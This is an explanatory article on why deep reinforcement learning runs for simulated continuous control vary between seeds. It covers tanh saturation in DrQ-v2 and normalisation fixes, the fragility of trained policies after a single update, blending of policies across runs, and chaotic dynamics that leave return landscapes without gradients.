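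Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, asked why DrQ-v2's results differ so much between seeds. They chose five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite on which published results had a large standard deviation relative to the mean. The tasks are to make a walker walk, a hopper hop, an arm reach for a small target, a finger turn a hinged object, and a two-link pendulum (the acrobot) swing itself upright. An episode's return cannot exceed 1,000. They ran 40 seeds per task, trained each for 1,000 episodes, and scored every run over ten episodes.

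These tasks are atypical of the suite. In the published results, the standard deviation was 74 per cent of the mean on the finger task and 22 per cent on the reaching task, but only about 1 per cent on the tasks that varied least, such as balancing a pole.

### A few runs account for most of the spread

On the walker, most runs learned to walk well and ended with similar scores. Several others had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of these made none in the next 500. The 40 runs had a mean score of 769 and a standard deviation of 350. If nine runs had scored 120 and the other 31 had scored 957, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same, so failures in about a fifth of the runs could account for nearly all of the spread.

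Some runs on other tasks also failed to learn, but the remaining runs on those tasks differed more from each other than on the walker. Eliminating the failures would therefore reduce the spread most on the walker.

### Initial weights, fragile tasks and poor image features

The failed runs fell behind early, but the random initial weights and the random actions that fill the replay buffer before training don't seem to be the cause. For each task, Bjorck and colleagues drew ten combinations of initial weights and buffer contents and started two runs from each. The paired runs differed in everything random that came later, such as exploration noise and batch sampling. If some starting points were bad, both runs of a pair would tend to fail, but the correlation between paired scores was close to zero on all five tasks.

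In this design, the correlation estimates how much of the variance the shared start explains. If the start decided the outcome, the correlation would be near 1, and the test rules that out. But with only ten pairs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.3, so the start could still explain a fifth of the variance on any one task. The test also does not compare different ways of drawing the initial weights, which can have a large effect. When the researchers made the initial weights of the last layers 100 times smaller, the walker's average fell from 769 to 386.

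This result is compatible with the DQN experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which runs that differed only in their initial weights reached very different outcomes. Changing the initial weights is enough to make two runs reach different outcomes, but so is changing almost anything else, so runs that share their initial weights can still do so.

Another possibility is that the tasks are fragile and reward only a very precise policy. To test this, Bjorck and colleagues took ten good policies per task and replaced some of their actions with random ones. The return fell gradually as the proportion of random actions rose, which rules out tasks in which a single wrong action ruins the episode. But a good policy could still be hard to find from a random start, and the experiment did not test small changes to the actor's weights, which alter the actions in every state.

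Luck in the ten scoring episodes explains only a little of the variation between runs. On the walker, the variance between runs was about 80,000. The variance between episodes of the same run was about 1,900, which averaging over ten episodes reduces to about 190. Luck mattered most on the reaching task, but even there, scoring each run over 100 episodes instead of ten would have reduced the standard deviation between runs by less than a fifth.

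The researchers also suspected the encoder. An agent needs useful image features to learn a good policy, but it may need a good policy to see the images it can learn those features from. They gave new runs the encoder from episode 500 of a successful run. The average standard deviation over the five tasks fell only from 181 to 174, and on the walker it rose from 350 to 429. They also tried training the encoder early on with a *self-supervised* objective, which needs no rewards and makes the encoder produce similar features for neighbouring frames, but this did not solve the problem either.

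Poor early features are therefore not the main cause of the walker's failures. The test is less conclusive for the other tasks. On the acrobot, the borrowed encoder reduced the standard deviation from 76 to 40, but each variant had only ten seeds. The test also left the later layers of the actor and critic with random weights.

### How tanh stops the actor

Bjorck and colleagues then examined individual walker runs. While a run was making no progress, its actor's gradient was very small and the average size of its actions was close to 1, the limit of the range. All the runs seemed to start this way. Most left this state and improved steadily, but the actors in the failed runs stayed saturated until the end.

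The last step of DrQ-v2's actor is the function tanh, which turns any number u into an action a = tanh(u) between −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(u), which is the same as 1 − a². By the chain rule, the critic's estimate changes with a weight θ of the actor as follows:

∂Q/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂Q/∂aᵢ) × (1 − aᵢ²) × (∂uᵢ/∂θ)

The sum has one term for each joint i. The middle factor shrinks rapidly as u grows:

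| u | tanh(u) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.000000008 |

Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each unit of knee torque, and u rises by 0.1 for each unit of some weight. At u = 0, the gradient for that weight is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. At u = 3 it is about 0.002, and at u = 10 it is less than two billionths. The critic may correctly estimate that a smaller torque would be better, but almost none of its gradient reaches the actor's weights.

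This differs from the deadlock on 1D-TOY, where the critic itself was flat at the actor's action. The actors there had also drifted to saturation before the first reward, while the walkers received some reward from the start. Because DDPG adds exploration noise after the tanh, a saturated walker still tries different actions, and its critic can learn from them.

DrQ-v2 uses Adam, which rescales gradients, so small gradients alone might not stop it from learning. But Adam's divisor includes a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, so it cannot restore a gradient far below that. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(u) rounds to exactly 1 once u exceeds about 9, and the gradient is then exactly zero. An actor can also be saturated in only some states, and the unsaturated states then dominate the update. Most runs still escape, possibly because the encoder keeps changing, which changes the actor's inputs.

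*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a similar stall in a simulated flight controller. The slope of the actor's tanh fell to 0.001 or less, and learning slowed. With a penalty on abrupt changes in the action, the slope stayed at 0.6 or above.

Saturated outputs can be correct, since full torque is sometimes the best action. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), a SAC policy that had almost finished training and performed steadily still passed many large values to tanh. The slope of tanh was below 0.05 for 46 per cent of them. Saturation was a problem for the walker because it happened before the walker had learned anything.

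### Fixes that limit the input to tanh

The plots of individual runs show that saturation and failure occur together, but not that one causes the other. The fixes are a better test of causation because several of them keep u small in different ways.

Bjorck and colleagues' main fix is *penultimate normalisation*. The actor's last hidden layer produces a list of features, and a final linear layer turns these into u. The fix divides the features by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that they always have length 1:

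u = L (Λ / |Λ|)

Here Λ is the list of features and L is the final linear layer. Normalisation limits the size of u for each joint to the length of that joint's weights in L. Suppose the features have length 50 and the weights have length 0.5. Without normalisation, u could reach 25, where the slope of tanh is almost zero, but with normalisation u is at most 0.5 and the slope is at least 0.79. The actor can still learn to use full torque by increasing the weights in L, but growth in the earlier layers no longer saturates the tanh.

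A second fix leaves the network unchanged and penalises large values of u by adding λu² to the actor's loss, with λ set to one millionth. This small penalty works because its gradient does not pass through tanh. At u = 3, the critic's gradient in the example above is more than 3,000 times as large as the penalty's, so the penalty hardly affects learning. At u = 10, the penalty's gradient is more than 1,000 times as large as the critic's and pulls u back towards zero.

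The researchers compared these fixes with several standard methods for stabilising neural networks. They ran the unmodified agent with 40 seeds per task and each variant with ten. The table gives averages over the five tasks and the standard deviation on the walker.

| Change to DrQ-v2 | Mean score | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation, walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
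| Unit-length features, actor | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Unit-length features, actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Penalty on u | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Direct limit on u | 438 | 85 | 17 |
| Layer normalisation | 507 | 142 | 14 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits a layer's weights) | 279 | 105 | 128 |
| Learning rate raised gradually from zero | 384 | 169 | 423 |
| Gradients capped at 1 | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Smaller initial weights in last layers | 279 | 199 | 444 |

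The walker column is strong evidence that saturation causes the failures. The five methods that limit u or normalise the features behind it all reduced the standard deviation to about 17 or less and averaged above 950. A gradual start, capped gradients and smaller initial weights do not prevent large activations later, and they left the spread at least as large as before. With either the penalty or the normalisation of actor and critic, none of the ten walker runs saturated.

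The other columns show that a low spread can come with poor scores. Spectral normalisation reduced the average standard deviation partly by making the scores worse. The direct limit on u failed on the acrobot, where it averaged 13 against 122 for the unmodified agent. The acrobot has one motor, and on such tasks the method keeps the actor's output between −0.76 and 0.76. Bjorck and colleagues suspect that this restriction caused the failure.

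Normalising the critic's features as well raised the mean score from 478 to 568 but did not reduce the spread further. On the reaching task, the critic's estimates often fluctuated sharply without this change but rose steadily with it, which gives the actor a more consistent direction to follow.

Another approach is to leave the actor saturated and restore the missing gradient. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) adds a term to SAC's actor update that bypasses the factor 1 − a². It reports a negative result on a driving simulator and on bang-bang control, where the action switches between its two limits. A stronger gradient is not always enough, though SAC may need it less than DDPG because SAC already encourages varied actions.

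### The combined agent

Bjorck and colleagues then built a *combined agent* with unit-length features in both networks, the penalty on u, and self-supervised training for the first 10,000 steps. They ran it with 40 seeds per task. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | DrQ-v2 | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122.0 ± 76.0 | 227.7 ± 59.0 |
| Finger | 278.6 ± 221.2 | 653.5 ± 183.1 |
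| Hopper | 176.2 ± 90.3 | 231.1 ± 40.8 |
| Reaching arm | 678.0 ± 167.3 | 893.4 ± 120.0 |
| Walker | 769.1 ± 350.1 | 964.2 ± 6.2 |
| Average | 404.8 ± 181.0 | 594.0 ± 81.8 |

The spread fell and the score rose on all five tasks, but about 70 per cent of the fall in the average standard deviation comes from the walker. Over the other four tasks, the average fell by 27 per cent, from 139 to 101. Saturation thus explains almost all of the walker's spread, but the runs on the other tasks still differ for other reasons.

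The combined agent also tolerated larger learning rates. At 30 times the default, it walked in every run and averaged 960 on the walker, with a standard deviation of 5. DrQ-v2 was about as consistent, with a standard deviation of 6, but it averaged 26 and did not walk in any run.

The researchers had developed these fixes on the same five tasks, so they also tried the combined agent on 16 more, with ten seeds each. Over all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half. On four of the new tasks, including running and standing with the walker, it fell to a tenth or less. The combined agent did worse than DrQ-v2 at making a cheetah run and a four-legged body walk. Raising the learning rate tenfold markedly improved both results, which suggests the fixes had made learning too slow on those two tasks.

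### Sparse rewards

The combined agent still varied most on five tasks, four of which have sparse rewards: the finger and reaching tasks, swinging up a pendulum, and a version of the cart and pole that gives a reward only when the pole is upright. On such tasks, using the smaller of two critics' estimates can leave both critics stuck at zero. If one critic outputs zero everywhere, the smaller estimate is never above zero, so nearly all the targets are zero and the other critic learns to output zero too. Bjorck and colleagues saw this happen on the pendulum task.

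They therefore used the average of the two critics' estimates in the targets and kept the smaller estimate for the actor's update. They also continued the self-supervised training throughout the run. Over ten seeds, these changes together reduced the average standard deviation on the four sparse tasks from 248 to 59 and raised the mean score from 690 to 837. Neither change was enough alone. The standard deviation was still 319 on the pendulum task with only the averaged targets, and 360 on the cart and pole task with only the longer self-supervised training.

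Waiting for the first reward before training, a precaution that would probably help on 1D-TOY, made little difference here.

With both changes, the extended agent's average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of DrQ-v2's. The reduction took a few lines of code, but it applies to one agent and one collection of tasks. Bjorck and colleagues expected that the best fixes for other algorithms might differ.

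### Normalisation in newer agents

Several recent agents for continuous control include similar fixes. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduced MR.Q, which has a deterministic actor and learns its values much as TD3 does. It uses Bjorck and colleagues' penalty on u, mainly to avoid poor local optima when rewards are sparse. A successor to MR.Q in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the penalty at the same strength. The image-based agent in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) limits u directly, because exploration noise added before tanh has little effect once tanh is saturated.

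The penalty's contribution to MR.Q is less clear. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), MR.Q scored 10,492 with its default penalty and 10,587 without it. That test used one training seed, so it cannot show whether the penalty prevents occasional failures.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which takes normalisation furthest. SimbaV2 builds on SAC and learns from state numbers, not images. It scales the features to length 1 after each main block of the network and rescales the weights to length 1 after every update. This is meant to keep the size of each update steady relative to the weights, not to prevent saturation. Scaling a list to length 1 discards its original size, so the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) become identical. SimbaV2 preserves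 the difference by appending a constant to the input list before scaling it.

Lee and colleagues report 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean, but the standard deviation between seeds can be roughly estimated from these using their formula. Averaged over the five tasks that Bjorck and colleagues studied, it is about 63 for Simba, which preceded SimbaV2 and uses layer normalisation. For SimbaV2 it is about 35 if each result covers five seeds and 49 if it covers ten, and the paper is unclear about which is correct. The spread may therefore have fallen, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell. On the walker, Simba's standard deviation was already only about 5.

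Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested how normalisation affects the spread between runs. They added penultimate normalisation, layer normalisation or both to PPO and SAC, and trained 100 seeds on each of 59 tasks, again using state numbers as input. They averaged each run's score over the whole of training, then measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these averages. Normalisation narrowed this range for PPO, especially when they used both kinds, but for SAC the range generally stayed the same or grew.

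SAC may benefit less from normalisation because its objective rewards random actions, which discourages the actor from settling at the action limits. Bjorck and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SAC's outputs saturated after researchers removed that reward. DDPG's objective lacks this reward, so normalisation could help it more. However, Tanaka and Mahmood did not test DDPG or TD3.

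## Walking policies that fail after one more update

Bjorck and colleagues checked that good policies can survive some random actions, but they did not test small changes to the weights, which training makes with every update. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a trained policy's return changes after a single update, and found that one update can turn a steady walk into a fall.

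The experiments used TD3, SAC and PPO, not DDPG. The TD3 results are the most relevant because TD3, like DDPG, trains a deterministic actor using a critic's gradient. The *return landscape*, which is the return as a function of the actor's weights, depends only on the network, the body and the task, not on the training algorithm, so a DDPG actor with the same layers has the same landscape. However, DDPG may reach different parts of it and take steps of a different size.

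### A thousand updates from each policy

Rahn and colleagues used four bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the walker) in Brax, a physics simulator that can run many episodes in parallel. On each body, they trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved the policy at ten points in every run, which gave 600 policies per body. The TD3 and SAC runs lasted one million steps, and the PPO runs lasted 60 million.

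1. Compute one update from a new batch of data.
2. Run the updated policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps, from a fixed starting position, and record the return.
3. Go back to the saved policy and repeat, 1,000 times in all.

The simulated dynamics were deterministic, and the researchers switched off the random actions of SAC and PPO for the test. An updated policy would therefore get the same return every time, so the 1,000 returns differ only because the weights differ. These differences are small, because Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less in one update, and the learning rate for TD3 was 0.0003.

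To measure how often an update does serious damage, Rahn and colleagues defined the *left-tail probability*. It is the share of updates that leave less than half the usual return, where the usual return is the most common value (the mode) among the 1,000:

left-tail probability = P[ 0 ≤ R < ½ × mode(R) ]

Suppose we try 1,000 different updates on the same walking policy, and 900 of them produce a return of about 3,000 while the other 100 produce a return of 800. The mode is 3,000, the left-tail probability is 10 per cent, and the mean is 2,780, which is not close to the return of any updated policy.

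Many of the saved policies had such a tail. For the most fragile ones, about a tenth of updates cut the return by more than half. All three algorithms produced fragile policies. TD3 and SAC policies also varied in this way on five DeepMind Control Suite tasks with four-legged and humanoid bodies, so the effect is not limited to Brax.

A plot of the return over a small plane in weight space around one fragile SAC policy for Hopper showed a jagged surface. The surface looked about as jagged after it was magnified twice, so steps much smaller than an ordinary update can still change the return sharply.

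### Policies with the same average

Policies with nearly the same average return after an update can differ greatly in how much their returns vary. Two TD3 policies for HalfCheetah averaged 5,152 and 5,142, but their standard deviations were 442 and 2,042. The cheetah with the lower standard deviation stays close to the ground, while the other often tips up into the air and sometimes ends up on its back. Two TD3 walkers averaged 2,241 and 2,229, with standard deviations of 94 and 922. The walker with the lower standard deviation is more upright, while the other leans backwards.

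Discounting gives a fast walker that soon falls a higher return than one that stands still, and it may also lead training to a risky gait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe gait earns 1 point per step and never falls, while a faster gait earns 1.12 points per step but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 100 for the safe gait and about 102 for the risky one. Over a 1,000-step episode without discounting, the safe gait earns 1,000 points and the risky one only about 710. Training with either DDPG or TD3 would therefore favour the risky gait, although it scores worse on the undiscounted return that researchers report.

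Rahn and colleagues ran another experiment to help determine whether fragility comes from the gait or from the particular weights. They used behaviour cloning to train new networks to imitate five policies from each of ten TD3 runs. The clones scored about as well as their teachers. If fragility came from the gait alone, clones of fragile teachers should be fragile too. The correlation between the left-tail probabilities of teacher and clone was 0.98 on HalfCheetah and 0.76 on Ant, but only 0.45 on Hopper and 0.22 on the walker.

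On HalfCheetah, fragility seems to depend on the gait, while on the walker much of it may depend on the weights. The low correlations could also come from imperfect copying, or from updating the clones with a step of imitation instead of a TD3 update. Across the four tasks, clones were about as fragile as their teachers on average. The clones were trained without a critic, so TD3's way of updating the actor can't be the only source of fragility. DDPG's policies are therefore probably fragile too, though nobody has measured how often.

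### A good walk until the misstep

A low return after an update could mean that the whole gait has become worse or that the body moves well and then falls. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues chose ten TD3 policies per task, all with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they picked one update that left the return within 10 per cent of the average and one that left it below half the mode, then compared the two resulting episodes step by step.

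In nearly every pair, both policies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The walker fell, which ended the episode. The cheetah got stuck and collected little or no reward, though it sometimes recovered to its earlier rate. Hopper and Ant showed the same pattern.

The failing policy therefore runs almost as well as its neighbour for most of the time before it falls. A tiny difference in torque grows from step to step until one foot lands somewhere the gait can't recover from. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, analyse such diverging trajectories with chaos theory.

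The researchers chose these pairs of episodes because one episode in each had failed, so the comparison shows how failures happen but not how common they are. Failures do not seem to be limited to the fixed starting position. In three TD3 runs on Ant and the walker, the left-tail probability was also substantial when episodes began from other states the policies had visited in training.

### How one bad update affects a comparison of seeds

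The final score depends on the update at which training stops. Suppose ten runs have all reached policies that usually score 3,000, and a tenth of updates reduce the score to 1,000. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten runs stops just after a bad update. The standard deviation between runs would be about 600 points on average, even though the runs do not differ in any lasting way.

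This is an extreme case, because most policies are less fragile. Researchers also normally average several episodes from slightly different starting positions, and some of these episodes may avoid the misstep. Averaging scores from several late points in training, as Fujimoto and colleagues did in their ablations, further reduces this part of the spread without changing the training.

Bad updates cannot explain a lasting gap in score between two runs, because most policies with nearby weights walk well and the next update usually restores the score. If one run stays a thousand points below another for hundreds of thousands of steps, the two have probably settled in different parts of the landscape. Rahn and colleagues looked for signs of this by examining the landscape between policies.

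### Blending two policies

They took two TD3 policies with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and mixed them weight by weight:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

At α = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of the two. There is no obvious reason such a blend should be able to walk.

The researchers paired some fragile policies with steadier ones from the same run that had similar average returns. The return along the line between the two policies in each pair changed from jagged to smooth but never collapsed, even though the policies were at least 100,000 training steps apart. The line between policies from different runs crossed wide regions of very low return.

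They then measured this on a larger sample, with 500 random pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs on each task. They made 100 blends of each pair and estimated the average return around each blend by adding small random disturbances to its weights. A blend counted as a collapse if this average was below 10 per cent of the return of the worse original policy. Pairs from the same run rarely had a blend that collapsed, while pairs from different runs often did. A smaller test with PPO on four Atari games showed the same difference.

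If both original policies score 3,000, a blend must score below 300 to meet the threshold, so one that still walks, but poorly, would not be counted.

Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, two runs with different seeds and final scores may have settled into different gaits, with regions of failing policies between them.

### Different gaits or reordered units

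The collapse between runs could also come from the order of the hidden units, which affects an actor's weights but not its policy. Take a controller with two hidden units whose torque is always twice the lean s:

torque = 2 × ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(−s)

Swapping the two units gives different weights but the same policy. If we blend the swapped weights with the originals, the torque a quarter of the way between them is only a quarter of what it should be. Halfway, all the weights are zero and so is the torque, so a body that relied on this controller to stay upright would fall.

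The same thing happens in larger networks. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that blending a trained network with a reordered copy of itself tends to produce a high error. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several policy networks separately on the same demonstrations of robots using tools. Simple blends of these policies lost much more performance than blends made after matching the hidden units. Since the policies had learned from the same examples, a large part of the loss came from the order of the units rather than from different behaviour.

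Runs with different seeds start from different random weights, so unit 17 in one actor has no relation to unit 17 in another. Within a run, each unit keeps its place and changes gradually. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear interpolation between networks usually works if the networks shared the early part of their training or if someone has aligned their units. Pairs from the same TD3 run meet the first condition, while pairs from different runs meet neither. We would therefore expect the contrast that Rahn and colleagues found even if every seed had learned the same gait.

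The experiment can't be used as evidence for separate families of behaviour until someone removes the effect of unit order, though it doesn't rule them out. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, do this by feeding the same inputs to both networks, pairing the units whose outputs are most strongly correlated, and then blending the weights. On image tasks, this preserved much more of what the original networks had learned than blending without pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Git Re-Basin*, aligned separately trained image classifiers and found that, in some cases, blending them caused no loss.

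If alignment removed the collapse between TD3 runs, different gaits would not be needed to explain it. A collapse that remained would be harder to interpret, because alignment can fail. *Git Re-Basin* reports finding no good straight-line connections early in training, and Rahn and colleagues' sample includes policies saved after only 50,000 steps.

Behaviour cloning would test this more directly. A clone starts from new random weights but learns the teacher's behaviour, so a collapse between the two could hardly come from different gaits. If collapses were as common between teachers and their clones as between policies from different runs, unit order would be enough to explain the result. Rahn and colleagues trained suitable clones but used them to study fragility.

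Even if return collapses on the straight line between two policies, another route between them may avoid the collapse. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the size and shape of the network, all the policies above any given return form a single connected set. Any policy could then be changed gradually into any other without the return dropping below the worse of their two returns. The theorem guarantees only that such a route exists, and training may never find it.

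The result for pairs of policies from the same run is more secure. The weights changed a lot after the first saved policy, but there was rarely a region of collapse between a run's earlier and later weights. This fits the idea that early training fixes the basic policy and later training refines it. But the gait could also change a good deal without the weights crossing a region of collapse, and Rahn and colleagues did not measure how much it changed.

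### Rejecting harmful updates

Blends of policies from the same run show that a straight line can lead from a fragile policy to a steadier one. Following that line requires already having the steadier policy, so Rahn and colleagues tried to find a similar path by filtering TD3's proposed updates.

1. Compute N separate updates from the current policy, run each resulting policy for an episode, and average the worst tenth of the returns.
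2. Apply one proposed TD3 update, and repeat step 1 from the new policy.
3. Keep the update if the new average is at least (1 − δ) times the old one, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise restore the networks and the replay buffer to their earlier state.

The procedure uses the average of the worst tenth of returns, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), because bad policies can score well on left-tail probability alone. For example, a walker that always falls on its second step has a left-tail probability of zero, since its return can't drop far below its usual level. Averaging all the returns would mask a few very low ones among many high ones. Rahn and colleagues compared several cut-offs and found that the worst tenth gave the best balance between score and steadiness.

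They applied the procedure to at least ten TD3 policies per task, five times each, and compared it with ordinary TD3 training from the same policies. After 40 gradient steps, the left-tail probability had fallen more with rejection than with ordinary training. This comparison matters because an unusually fragile policy would tend to become steadier after a few updates anyway.

The experiment shows that TD3's own updates can often lead out of a fragile region. But it covered only forty steps, a tiny part of a training run, so it doesn't show that runs trained with rejection from the start would score well or end closer together across seeds.

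That is hard to test because each proposed update needs 2N episodes. With N = 100, that is up to 200,000 simulated steps, so five proposed updates could use as many steps as the original training run. A parallel simulator makes this manageable for a short repair at the end of training. On a real robot, each episode could end in a fall.

### Cheaper ways to avoid fragile policies

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) looks for flat parts of the landscape without running extra episodes. At each update, its modified version of PPO finds the small change in the weights that appears to do the most harm, computes the gradient at those altered weights, and applies it to the original ones. This takes roughly one extra gradient calculation per update. In a simple navigation task, ordinary PPO learned the shortest path, through a narrow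 gap between two obstacles, where a slight disturbance could cause a collision. The modified version kept a safer distance. It was also more robust to disturbed actions on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (*Moments Matter*, 2026) have the same aim as Rahn and colleagues but consider the earlier procedure too computationally demanding for large tasks. Their method, also for PPO, uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns from a state instead of only the average. From this distribution they compute either the skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, or the kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to it. They subtract a multiple of that number from the *advantage*, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. They hope that avoiding states with extreme predicted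 outcomes will also keep the weights out of fragile regions.

Each version was trained with ten seeds on the same four Brax bodies. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over the seeds.

| Task | PPO | PPO with rejection | PPO with distributional critic | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
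| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about three quarters on Hopper and the walker, much more than rejection did, while returns stayed comparable. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO had the lowest spread, and the kurtosis penalty increased it by more than half.

Jabs and colleagues suggest that their method helps where the critic's estimates do not follow the actual returns after an update. The correlations between the two, 0.74 on HalfCheetah and only 0.20 on the walker, fit this explanation. But the kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about a quarter on Ant and three quarters on Hopper, although their correlations were almost the same (0.49 and 0.50). Four tasks are too few to establish the explanation.

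It is also unclear how the penalty works. In the paper's formula, the penalty depends on the state but not on the action. In a basic policy gradient, subtracting such a term leaves the average update unchanged, because the term does not favour any action over another. The effect may therefore come from PPO's limit on the size of policy changes, or from a change in how noisy the updates are.

DDPG and TD3 do not use an advantage, so the penalty would need a different form in those algorithms, perhaps as part of the critic's value for each action. The table shows the spread around each finished policy, not the spread between the ten seeds, so a method could make every policy steadier while some runs still end in a slow shuffle and others in a fast stride.

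## Chaotic dynamics and returns that have no gradient

A smooth curve looks straight when magnified enough, and the slope of that line is the gradient at that point. Rahn and colleagues found a jagged landscape around one Hopper policy. If it stayed jagged at every magnification, the return would have no gradient there for an algorithm to follow. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues worked out when this can happen.

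### Separation against discounting

Suppose we start a simulated body twice with the same deterministic policy, from two states a tiny distance δ apart. In many systems the gap between the two trajectories changes exponentially:

gap after t steps ≈ δ × e^(λt)

The rate λ is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*. It is the limit of (1/t) × ln(gap after t steps / δ) as first δ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. The gap may grow faster in some directions than in others, and λ is the fastest rate.

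If λ is negative, the trajectories converge, as two swings of a pendulum with friction do. If λ is positive, the gap between them doubles every 0.69/λ steps. In a chaotic system, λ is positive even though the states stay within a limited region. A positive λ alone does not imply chaos, because a pencil balanced on its tip has one too.

Discounting counteracts this growth by giving each step γ times the weight of the one before. Separation grows faster than discounting shrinks it when λ is greater than −log γ. For γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.010, so λ exceeds it when gaps double in fewer than 69 steps.

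### The theorem

A function g is *Hölder continuous* at x with exponent α if, for some constant C and all y near x,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^α

With α = 1, the slope between x and any nearby point is at most C. With α = ½, a change of one millionth in x can change g by as much as C/1,000, which is a slope of 1,000 × C, and the limit on the slope keeps rising as the change gets smaller. A function that has a gradient at x satisfies the condition with α = 1, so if the largest exponent that works is below 1, g has no gradient at x.

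Wang and colleagues consider a deterministic policy with weights θ and its total discounted cost J(θ), which is the return with the sign reversed. They assume that the dynamics, the cost and the policy all have limited slopes, and that the states stay in a bounded region. If λ > −log γ, they prove that J is Hölder continuous in the weights with exponent

α = −log γ / λ

This exponent is below 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees the smoothness that a gradient requires.

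Two starting states a distance δ apart illustrate the proof. At step t, their costs differ by at most a constant times δ(γe^λ)ᵗ. If γe^λ is below 1, these differences shrink and add up to at most a fixed multiple of δ, so the slope is bounded. If it is above 1, the differences can grow until the two trajectories are as far apart as the region of states allows, which takes about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps. After that, the costs before discounting differ by at most a fixed amount per step, so discounting limits the rest of the sum to a constant times γᵀ, which equals δ^α. Making δ ten times smaller delays the full separation by only 2.3/λ steps, so it reduces the difference in total cost by much less than a factor of ten.

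### A one-dimensional example

In one of the paper's examples, the state s is a number between −1 and 1. The policy multiplies s by a single weight θ, and the simulator clips the result to the same range to give the next state. Each step adds a penalty of |s|. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty cannot exceed 100.

When θ = 1.1, a state that starts at exactly 0 stays there and incurs no penalty. Any other state moves away from 0 by 10 per cent per step, so λ = log 1.1 ≈ 0.095 and α ≈ 0.105.

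| Starting state | Steps until the state reaches 1 | Total discounted cost | Cost divided by starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 0.0001 | 97 | 42 | 420,000 |
| 0.000001 | 145 | 26 | 26 million |
| 0.00000001 | 194 | 16 | 1.6 billion |

When the starting state is one millionth away from 0, the paper's formula gives a cost of at least 23, and adding up the cost of each step gives 26. The last column shows the average slope of the cost between 0 and the starting state. This slope grows without limit as the starting state approaches 0, so the cost has no gradient at 0.

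Only one state here is highly sensitive to small displacements. From 0.5, a small displacement hardly matters, because both trajectories reach 1 within eight steps and stay there. In a chaotic system, most states can be as sensitive as that one state.

### From the state to the weights

The table varies the starting state, whereas training varies the weights, and in this example the cost responds very differently to the two. From a start at exactly 0, the cost is zero for every value of the weight θ.

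Most neural networks also have offsets among their weights, which change the result. Suppose the policy outputs 1.1s + b. If b = 0, a run that starts at 0 still has zero total cost. If b is one millionth, the first step moves the state off 0, the state reaches 1 after 121 steps, and the total cost is about 33. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with a random policy. Its randomness and offset vanish together as one weight goes to zero, and the exponent is the same.

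The general proof uses the same mechanism. A small change in the weights changes the action at every step proportionally. Each changed action shifts the next state slightly, and the cost from that state onwards can change as steeply as in the table. Discounting keeps the sum of these changes finite, so the exponent that holds for states also holds for weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds how rough the return landscape can be but does not prove that any particular landscape is that rough. If every state costs the same, the landscape is flat however chaotic the dynamics are. Two walkers half a stride out of step can be in very different states and still earn nearly the same reward. Wang and colleagues expect real roughness when the separated trajectories keep incurring different costs and γ is close to 1, but they left the details to later work. When the dynamics are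 linear and the costs quadratic, the landscape is almost smooth.

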